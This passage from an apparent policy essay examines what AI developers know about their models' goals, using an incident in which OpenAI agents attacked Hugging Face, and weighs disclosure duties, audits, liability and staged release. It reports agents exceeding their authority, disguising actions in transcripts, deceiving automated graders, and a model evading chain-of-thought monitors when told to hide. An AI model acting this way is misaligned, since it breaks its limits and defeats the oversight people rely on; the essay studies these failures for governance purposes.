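Before the investigation, METR had listed questions that outsiders should try to answer after such an incident. According to The Decoder, these included whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. These questions directly concern a model's goals.

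The investigation at OpenAI covered none of them. OpenAI's own review traced some of the behaviour to training, but Wijk and colleagues did not check that account. They also could not test the main model in new situations, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

The investigators also had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI analysts, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that some analysts had deliberately misled them, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

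The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

Detailed records still helped the investigators narrow down the agents' possible goals, though not to a single one. The investigators could rule out that the agents didn't know the attack was out of bounds, and they found no sign in the agents' reasoning that the attempts to alter transcripts were meant to fool humans. A customer with only black-box access could not have done either.

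### What OpenAI's chief scientist says the company does not know

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed" and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company (Pachocki, 2026). He distinguished goal alignment, whether a model tries to accomplish the task it has been given, from value alignment, whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. Value alignment is closer to what a buyer would need to know about a model's goals.

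Value alignment depends on how a model generalises from its training to new situations. According to Pachocki, researchers have no satisfactory theory of this and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He gives the example of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents kept to the rule against manipulating people but broke other rules that were equally in the spirit of their training.

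Without such a theory, OpenAI has to rely on observation, and its main method has been to monitor chains of thought. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training. This makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself free of pressure to look good.
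- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

These reasons help explain why Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors in the tests where it was instructed to hide. They also suggest that a developer can know less about its newest model's goals than it knew about an older model's. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing since July, so it may notice more of its models' behavior even as it understands less about the reasons for that behavior.

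Pachocki also states that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He could be right without knowing either model's goals. The essay gives no measurements for the comparison, but OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks supports it. Some of the improvement could be illusory if Astra is also better at avoiding detection.

Sellers can have a motive to claim ignorance, but Pachocki's claims are more credible than most because he uses them to argue for limits on companies like his own. He writes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But a statement about the whole industry does little to disadvantage OpenAI, and it may make it easier for a developer with bad news to stay silent, as in Dye's model.

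### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This time the developer knew about the problem before its customers did.

Only a developer that was at least partly informed could have done this. A fully ignorant developer might cancel a release to save money or in response to a public scandal, but it could not single out a model because of private bad news, since it would have none.

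Buyers can also learn something about the models on sale from developers' decisions to withhold others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and that internal tests flag half of the misaligned models and 1% of the aligned ones. If developers withhold every flagged model (50 misaligned and 9 aligned), they release 941. Of those, 50 are misaligned, or about 5.3%, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. Buyers who trusted developers to do this could treat a release as modest evidence that the model is aligned.

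This is the reverse of adverse selection. Someone who sells a lemon is rid of it, but a developer remains responsible for running its model and may suffer if the model causes an incident. After July, OpenAI had good reason to expect that a model exceeding its authority would cause trouble everyone could see. That reason for caution is weaker when a model's faults would stay hidden.

OpenAI's decision to shelve one model doesn't show that developers shelve every model with worrying results. Outsiders don't know how many models OpenAI released after similar findings, or how bad the results have to be before it cancels a release. The reported results also don't identify the model's goals. A model might exceed its authority because it gives too much weight to finishing the task, misunderstands its instructions, or seeks access for some other purpose. OpenAI could decide that the model was unfit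 for sale without knowing which of these was true.

### What kind of seller is an AI developer?

The best evidence that developers are ignorant about their own models is that OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data four days after OpenAI's own agents had finished carrying it out. OpenAI had the agents' full records and had already received several warnings, so this was a failure of attention that it could correct by reading its logs. But even after weeks of investigation, nobody could say with confidence what the agents would do in other circumstances, and reading more logs might not answer that question.

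One can also argue that developers are well informed. OpenAI had nearly all the evidence about the attack, and some of its employees had seen signs of trouble since May. OpenAI reports that the models were highly explicit in their chains of thought when trying to deceive the automated graders. Customers had none of this information. On this view, OpenAI's ignorance was a choice or an organisational failure, and a buyer should treat the company as responsible for whatever its records contain.

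That argument is persuasive about actions but much weaker about goals, because reading the records improved OpenAI's knowledge of its models' goals far less than its knowledge of their actions. The argument also relies on models continuing to write down their intentions, which Pachocki expects to become a less dependable source.

Overall, the evidence best fits a partly informed seller. OpenAI could tell that GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit for release, but it has no comparable way to establish that a model that passes its tests has good goals. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was good enough to sell, yet some copies of it joined the attack when they had reduced safeguards, an impossible task and other agents to follow. Developers therefore resemble the sellers in Levin's framework who can recognise only the worst grade.

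This classification rests mostly on evidence from OpenAI, which has published far more about its incident than most companies would. Other developers may know more or less about their models. The classification could also change if researchers learned to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. A developer could demonstrate this ability by recording its predictions about a new model before testing it and then showing that they were correct, including where similar models behave differently.

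## Which remedies still work when neither side knows?

If a developer can recognise only crude misalignment, a law could make it publish what it finds, but no law could make it disclose subtler misalignment that it can't detect. Whether a remedy helps therefore depends on how much someone has to know for it to take effect.

### Duties to disclose

A disclosure duty requires a company to share information it already has. It could give buyers a developer's records of tests, retraining and incidents. A three-day reporting deadline, for example, would have shortened the delay between when OpenAI reportedly learned of the Medicare incident and when the Australian government did.

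A disclosure duty can't make a developer publish goals it doesn't know. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, George Washington Law Review, 2024) argues that some proposed AI disclosure rules demand information that nobody can collect. For example, one set of US government guidelines asks developers to outline a project's potential impacts or risks, but Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can tell in advance which impacts are likely or how serious they will be. They have similar doubts about rules that require developers to explain how a model reaches its outputs, because researchers disagree about what counts as a good explanation.

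A developer required to state a model's goals would have to explain what the model is doing now and predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested, so it would probably write vague warnings. It could comply much more easily with a rule requiring it to disclose how it searched for harmful goals, how often the same search found goals that researchers had planted, and what it could not test.

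Even information that exists can be hard to collect. In 2020 a presidential order required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. According to Guha and colleagues, at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so, and the border agency at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. Developers could just as easily dispute what counts as a misaligned action, so a regulator would need staff able to check their reports. Requiring developers to publish test results can also discourage testing.

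### What outside auditors can find out

Tests and research can produce information that neither side had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers and includes the pursuit of wrong goals among the risks an auditor should examine.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
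|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The model's outputs and chain of thought, and some internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, past incidents, staff | Problems in anything they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
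| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, all relevant staff and their safety-related messages | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for the largest developers.

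The levels mostly measure how far an auditor has to trust the company. That matters a lot if the company may be hiding something it knows, but an auditor who verified everything an ignorant developer knew would still not know the model's goals. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques could remain even at level 3. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says its scheme aims to close the gap between what a company understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. If the company doesn't understand its model's goals, evaluators still won't understand them once that gap is closed.

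An audit can reveal more if it includes research. At level 2, auditors would use a model's internals to look for sandbagging, and at level 3 they would study those internals extensively. The experiments with planted behaviours suggest such searches would miss a lot. Auditors can also find things the developer overlooked, such as the warning signs in records that OpenAI had not examined.

Auditors, however, have to examine more than the product on sale. If they examine only a company's best-behaved model, they may miss a riskier one that the company uses internally, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

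### Access and independence

In September 2026 both leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised outsiders much more access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge on September 12. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

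Anthropic's scheme began in October with six researchers from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they received company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of the scheme's three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

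OpenAI's arrangements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The research group Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the project.

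Critics say this is less than Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge.

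How much these limits matter depends on what the developer knows. An assessor free to talk to anyone at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' behaviour before the company's leaders understood the danger. Access to saved models and training data, some of which OpenAI is offering, is more useful than access to staff for finding goals that no employee has noticed.

Auditors also need to be independent. In the leading proposals for licensed private auditors, AI developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls a key design flaw. This conflict of interest is worse when nobody can observe quality. A financial auditor who approves false accounts risks exposure when the company goes bankrupt, but an auditor who passes a misaligned model may not be found out for years. Suppose that 100 of 1,000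 models are misaligned, and that two auditors each pass 99% of aligned models, but the strict one passes 20% of misaligned models and the lenient one 90%. If each audited all 1,000, the strict auditor would pass 911 and the lenient one 981, so developers would prefer the lenient one.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Customers could also insist on audits, as Brundage, who now leads an institute that promotes them, suggested to Fortune (2026) in January. But a customer worried only about her own losses would not pay for an audit that mainly protected strangers.

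### Who pays for better methods?

If no existing test can reveal a model's goals, more audits with the same tests won't help much, and somebody has to invent a better one. Private firms may spend too little on this. Suppose a new method would cost 60 to develop and would be worth 20 to each of eight developers. It would be worth 160 to them in total, but no single developer would pay 60 for a benefit of 20, and each would rather wait for a rival to publish the method. Developers would also ignore the benefit to people outside the industry, which might be the largest of all. A developer could keep the method secret or charge for it, but then fewer models would get tested, and outsiders would find it harder to check that the method worked.

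Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason for more optimism. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in a practice once candidates cited it as their reason for rejecting them. If publishing the method attracted recruits worth another 45, one developer would gain 65 in total and would pay the 60. However, this evidence comes from a chief executive describing his own company, and it concerns practices that recruits can recognise as good. Several years of expensive research on detecting goals might produce nothing to show them. Brundage and colleagues call on governments and philanthropists, as well as companies, to fund research that would make the higher levels of auditing possible.

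### Liability for defects nobody knew about

A court can order a developer to pay for harm even if nobody learns what goals its model had. Negligence depends on whether the developer took the care a reasonable firm would have taken, given what it knew or should have known. Because the test includes what the developer should have known, it can't escape liability by leaving its logs unread. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A court can investigate how OpenAI was run without knowing its models' goals.

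Negligence law provides no remedy when a careful firm would also have failed to detect the model's goal. In the earlier example of external harm, the developer would pay nothing if no test could have revealed the problem.

Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm regardless of what it should have known, so the developer would not sell the untested model and would have a much stronger reason to make it safer. Suppose alignment work could cut the chance of misalignment from 10% to 2%. Under negligence law, the work would raise the price from 85 to 97, a gain of 12. Under strict liability, the developer would go from selling nothing to earning 97 and paying an average of 40 for harm, a gain of 57.

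Under strict liability, the developer still acts on its own estimate of the risk. If that estimate was far too low, it would release the model and discover the mistake only when harm occurred. The victim also has to trace the harm to the model, which may be difficult if agents hide what they did. Strict liability can also deter developers from releasing worthwhile models, because they pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. For example, a model used in medical research might benefit millions of people who never pay its developer.

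### The EU's state-of-knowledge defence

The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect if the injured person shows that it is likely.

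However, the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular company knew. A developer that failed to read its own logs could not rely on this defence, but one whose model had a goal that no known method could detect might succeed. The defence therefore removes much of the advantage of strict liability when neither seller nor buyer could have known about the defect.

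Two features of the Directive narrow the gap. The relevant period includes any time the product remains within the manufacturer's control, for instance because the manufacturer can still update it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers would therefore have to keep up with new detection methods after release. The preamble also states that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts have yet to decide how that fits with the defence, or whether a goal is discoverable when the best methods find such goals only some of the time.

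Member states may keep existing national rules that deny manufacturers the defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if these serve the public interest and are proportionate. Under the 1985 directive that the new law replaces, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. Someone harmed by a model's undetectable goal might therefore receive compensation in some member states but not in others.

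Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and they can't claim for damage to property they use exclusively for work. A company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis.

### When both parties to a contract were mistaken

Contract law has long dealt with buyers and sellers who were both wrong about the goods. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), the Michigan Supreme Court considered the sale of a cow for about $80, a price that reflected the belief that she was barren. Before delivery, the sellers discovered that she was pregnant and worth at least $750, and refused to hand her over. The court held that they could cancel the sale if both sides had believed she was barren, because a barren cow is a substantially different animal from a breeding one. A dissenting judge objected that the buyer had thought she might breed, so the two sides had not shared a mistake.

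A shared mistake differs from shared uncertainty. In *Wood v. Boynton*, a Wisconsin case from 1885, a woman sold a jeweller a small stone for $1 when neither knew what it was. It turned out to be an uncut diamond worth about $700, and the court let the sale stand. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, similarly places the risk on a party who knows that her knowledge is limited but treats it as sufficient, which lawyers call conscious ignorance.

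Buyers of AI models are mostly in the same position as the woman with the stone. A buyer who has read that developers cannot verify their models' goals is uncertain about those goals, not mistaken about them. The buyer would have a better case if both sides had relied on a specific false belief, such as that a particular test could detect deception. Even then, the claim could fail if the buyer had agreed to accept the product as is, a clause software contracts often include. The usual remedy would also only undo the sale, which would do little for a monthly subscriber and would not help someone outside the sale who was injured.

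The parties can do better by agreeing in advance who bears the loss. A developer can promise to compensate a customer for harm without knowing how likely the harm is. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. But the developer and customer will account for harm to outsiders in their contract only if one of them would otherwise have to pay for it.

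### Losses too large to pay

A company held liable cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example could pay at most 500 of the 2,000 in harm. With a 10% chance of misalignment, it would expect to pay 50 rather than 200, so it would sell the model for 85 and keep 35 on average, even though the sale would on average do more harm than good. The larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of it that affects the developer's decision. No firm could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and no payment could compensate those who died.

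AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' money behind their assessments of risk. An insurer covering the full 2,000 loss would have to charge at least 200, and the developer would again decide not to sell. But the insurer has to estimate the 10% chance of that loss, and it knows no more about the model's goals than anyone else. Tomei and colleagues note that the opacity of AI systems makes vulnerabilities hard to assess, and that failures could spread across industries that depend on the same models.

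Insurers can respond to ignorance by refusing cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of policy terms that exclude AI. It recommends a national incident database to supply the missing figures on how often losses occur and how large they are. Insurers could not use those figures to estimate how likely a disaster is if nothing like it has happened before. The paper also recommends preparing a federal backstop, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents, for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. A backstop would help victims, but the public would pay for the worst outcomes, so developers would still have too little reason to prevent them.

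### Staged release and restricted use

A developer can limit losses without knowing a model's goals. It can release the model to a few customers first and add more if nothing goes wrong. It can also restrict what the model may do, for example by denying it access to payment systems or requiring a person to approve its actions.

In the running example, full release of the untested model causes an average net harm of 115. If benefits and harm are both proportional to use, a pilot with 5% of customers reduces this to 5.75. Full release becomes worthwhile only if a successful pilot lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 4.7%, which requires the pilot to expose at least 56% of misaligned models.

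Both assumptions could fail. A small pilot would not necessarily mean small losses, because one copy of a model might do as much damage as a thousand if it broke into the right computer system. Restrictions can also hide the problem they are meant to contain, since a model without access to valuable systems cannot misuse them, and its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with access. The developer learns more by loosening the restrictions gradually, but each step puts the model in a situation nobody has tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes in a model's tools or safeguards can make an earlier audit misleading, and a wider release often brings such changes.

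Staging also starts too late for some risks. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) objects to policies that let a company build an AI system freely and check it before deployment, because an advanced system could do serious harm during development and testing. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026. Restrictions must therefore cover a developer's internal use as well as its customers' use.

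Delay also has drawbacks. If the model is aligned, which is 90% likely in the example, 95% of its benefits are lost during the pilot. Restrictions such as human approval of every action can remove much of the reason for using an AI agent. A small pilot also produces less evidence about rare faults, and a developer that waits may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Amodei argues against stopping AI development altogether, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. He adds that well-built AI may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. But he wants the industry to slow down, and his proposed principles for legislation include limits on the speed of development. The case for waiting is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and the developer has a specific way to learn from the delay. If nobody is working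 on a better test, the developer will know little more about the model's goals after the wait than before it.

The table assumes that courts and regulators can enforce each remedy.

| Remedy | Informed seller | Partly informed seller | Ignorant seller | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Works | Works for what the seller knows | Reveals effort and incidents, not goals | It moves existing information |
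| Independent audit | Works with enough access | Works in part | Works only if it includes successful research | It checks claims and may find what the seller overlooked |
| Research on new tests | Adds little | Helps if it succeeds | Helps most if it succeeds | It creates information |
| Negligence | Works | Works for faults a careful firm would have found | Fails if a careful firm would also have been ignorant | It depends on what the seller should have known |
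| Strict liability | Works up to what the seller can pay | Same | Same, if the seller's estimate of the risk is sound | It does not depend on fault |
| Strict liability with a state-of-knowledge defence | Works up to what the seller can pay | Works for discoverable defects | Fails if nobody could have found the defect | The defence excuses unavoidable ignorance |
| Cancelling a contract for shared mistake | Does not apply, though fraud law may | Seldom works | Seldom works | Buyers who know they are ignorant bear the risk |
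| Staged release and restricted use | Works, but withholding a known lemon is better | Works at a cost | Works at a cost | They can limit losses whatever the model's goals |
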